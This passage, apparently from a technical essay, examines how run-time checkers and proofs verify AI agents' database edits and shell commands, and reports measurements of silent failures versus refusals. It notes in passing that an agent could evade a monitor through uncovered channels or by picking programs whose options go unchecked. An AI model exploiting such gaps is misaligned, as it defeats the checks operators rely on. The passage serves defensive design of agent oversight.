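Another option is to restrict the agent to a fixed set of operations, such as issuing a refund or changing an address, instead of letting it write SQL freely. Engineers could prove once that each operation preserves the invariant, and any sequence of them would then preserve it too. But the agent could no longer do anything the engineers didn't anticipate, and the operations would have to stay simple. If an operation follows chains of any length, for example to find everyone who reports to a manager directly or indirectly, its weakest precondition may not be expressible in the same logic.

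The remaining option is to evaluate each change instead of attempting a proof. Any single database is finite, so a checker can always determine whether a first-order rule holds in it. Oracle's assertions and OPA work this way. They accept rules and programs that are too complicated to prove anything about, but they have to repeat the check for every change. The agent also learns of a problem only when it proposes the change, possibly after an hour of work that depended on that change.

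### What makes a check expensive

Suppose a lender has ten million loans in a table and must keep their sum below a limit. If the database adds them all up after every change, it reads ten billion rows a day for 1,000 changes. If it stores the total, it only has to add 300 to that number when a loan rises from 500 to 800.

This works only if the stored total was already correct. The same kind of assumption lets Oracle check only the changed rows. The thesis *Program Transformation for Proving Database Transaction Safety* includes proofs that the assumption simplifies checks for several common kinds of rule, including foreign keys.

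A stored total limits throughput because every change has to update the same row. If each transaction locks that row for 5 milliseconds, the lender can process at most 200 changes a second.

A check can also be slow when it has to cover every order in which the actions could run. As in the Puppet example, ten independent actions can run in 3,628,800 orders. At a millisecond per order, checking them all takes about an hour. Twelve actions can run in 479,001,600 orders, which take about five and a half days to check.

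A checker can usually avoid checking every order in which the actions could run. If the state depends only on which actions have finished, ten actions lead to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, which it can check in about a second. If the actions affect unrelated data and no rule connects them, checking one order is enough.

SMT solvers face a similar explosion. A formula with n yes-or-no conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of answers. A solver that tried every combination, at a million a second, would need 18 minutes for 30 conditions and almost 36 years for 50. Real solvers rule out many combinations at once, and they answered the Cedar queries in milliseconds. But no known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest formulas.

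Restricting the language doesn't always keep checks fast. The logic that Itzhaky and colleagues use is decidable, but the time to decide a formula still grows exponentially in the worst case. When they compared their tool with Z3, a widely used solver, Z3 did well at confirming that no counterexample exists, while their tool was better at finding one. An operator could therefore run both and take whichever answer comes first.

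### When the solver runs out of time

A checker that relies on a solver needs a time limit, and its operator has to decide what to do with a change when the solver times out. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a day and the solver times out on 2% of them. As with the Kubernetes failure policy, the operator can refuse these 20 changes, which may all be valid, or admit them unchecked. The operator can also send them to a person, which means 20 reviews a day.

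If the solver can't prove something about every possible state, the checker can often fall back on evaluating the proposed change in the current state, which requires no search through other states. The checker then needs to refuse or refer only the changes it can't evaluate either.

A limit in seconds also makes the verdict depend on how busy the machine is, so the same change might pass at night and fail at noon. A limit on computation steps, which Kubernetes uses, gives the same verdict each time. The state can also change while the solver is running, so a check that depends on the current state needs a lock or a second check at commit.

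### Long tasks and several agents

In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues analyse how the work needed for verification grows with the length of a task and the number of agents. Systems that verify plans have so far handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. Software engineering tasks can take more than 100 actions and, according to the survey, autonomous research assistants can take more than 500.

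A check that has to cover every possible sequence of calls needs far more computation as tasks get longer. With ten possible calls at each step, a 30-step task has 10³⁰ possible sequences. Task length has little effect on a monitor that compares each call with a simple rule, because the work per call stays the same.

Many rules are easier to check than Dantas and colleagues imply. They count every token (a word or piece of a word) the model could write next, which gives about 100,000 choices per step. But if a rule depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about the system, a checker has to distinguish at most 1,048,576 states, however long the task is. AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, checked workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. However, it needs the whole workflow in advance, and an agent that decides what to do as it goes doesn't have one.

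Each additional agent multiplies the number of states. If each agent can be in 100 states, three agents have a million joint states and five have ten billion. Determining what a group of agents could bring about by cooperating is even harder. The problem becomes undecidable if the agents remember everything but can't see each other's internal state. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case for language models.

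Many production rules, such as "No production volume disappears without a recent backup", have to hold whatever the agents are trying to do. If all the agents' changes pass through one checker and commit one at a time, each check takes the same amount of computation with three agents as with three hundred, although the agents may have to wait longer. Predicting whether their plans will interfere with each other becomes difficult.

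Few measurements exist to test these estimates. Of the six run-time systems whose overhead the survey compares, only AgentSpec reported it in milliseconds, and no study in the survey measured the delay for a whole task. The survey's overhead comparison also includes no measured limits for several agents working concurrently.

### A proof is worth no more than its prediction

The checks described so far all apply to a predicted state. The checker's model predicts that action a in state s will lead to state M(s, a), but the state that actually follows, s′, may be different. A proof can establish that the invariant holds in M(s, a). The invariant also holds in s′ if the two states are the same, but the solver can't confirm that they are, because s′ depends on what Railway's or Amazon's servers do. If the prediction is wrong for one in 100 admitted changes, up to one in 100 can violate the invariant,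 however rigorous the proof is.

The model may omit an effect, such as the loss of backups when someone deletes a volume. It may also fail to recognise an action. Schneider discusses the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. This rule protects the file only if the monitor covers every way to send a message, and some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can't send email might put the same text in a calendar invitation.

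The state may also have changed since the agent looked at it. Suppose an agent reads a file and proposes to replace lines 40 to 49, but somebody has since added a line at the top. The edit succeeds without an error, but it deletes the line before the intended passage and leaves the passage's last line in place.

### Refusing more or letting silent failures through

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, September 2026) measured how often this kind of mistake happens without a warning. It distinguishes a clean failure, where the action has no effect and the agent finds out, from a silent failure, where the action has the wrong effect and nobody receives an error.

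For code edits, Althoubi fixed the correct result of 640 edits to 224 Python files in advance. The same edits were then expressed in several formats and applied to files whose lines had moved or whose indentation had changed:

| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact match with the old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Match that ignores spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
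| Approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |

An edit that locates its target by line number can silently change the wrong line, because any long enough file has a line 40. An edit that quotes the old text either matches or is rejected. Approximate matching lets far more edits go through but sometimes applies them in the wrong place, and its silent failure rate rose to 39.3% for edits with changes in several places.

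Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. Because it is this strict, it applied only about 51% of the single-place edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

For 1,000 such edits, approximate matching makes about 23 silent errors, while Robust-Apply makes almost none but refuses about 490 edits. Robust-Apply is therefore the better choice if a silent error is more than about 21 times as harmful as a refusal. That is easily true for a production configuration, but it may not be for code that a good test suite will check anyway.

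The study's other half concerns shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. The test set had 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones, which named programs that don't exist, contained syntax errors or used options the program doesn't have. The checker compared options with the program's help text:

| Check | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
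| Program exists, syntax is correct | 50.0% | 0% |
| Also long options (such as `--colour`) | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Also short options, except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| All options | 95.8% | 10.0% |

Every false refusal came from a real option that the checker hadn't found in the help text. Skipping ambiguous options reduced false refusals without letting more errors through, but only because none of the invalid commands in the test contained such an option. Once the checker had read a program's help text, a check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds.

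Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, probably a far higher share than a capable agent would produce. If an agent issued 1,000 commands and 20 were invalid, the checker in the fourth row would catch 19 of them but also refuse 69 valid ones. Many invalid commands also produce an error when run. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking only commands that fail the first two checks and warning the agent about suspicious options.

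The study doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes, because Althoubi created the errors artificially and tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of which were valid. The checks also test only whether an action will work as written, so a correctly written command that deletes the production database passes all of them.

Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and isn't trying to get past the checker. This matters most for the roughly 9% of the 482 test programs where the checker found no list of options and so accepts any option. An honest mistake will only occasionally involve one of these programs, but an agent trying to avoid the check could choose one deliberately.
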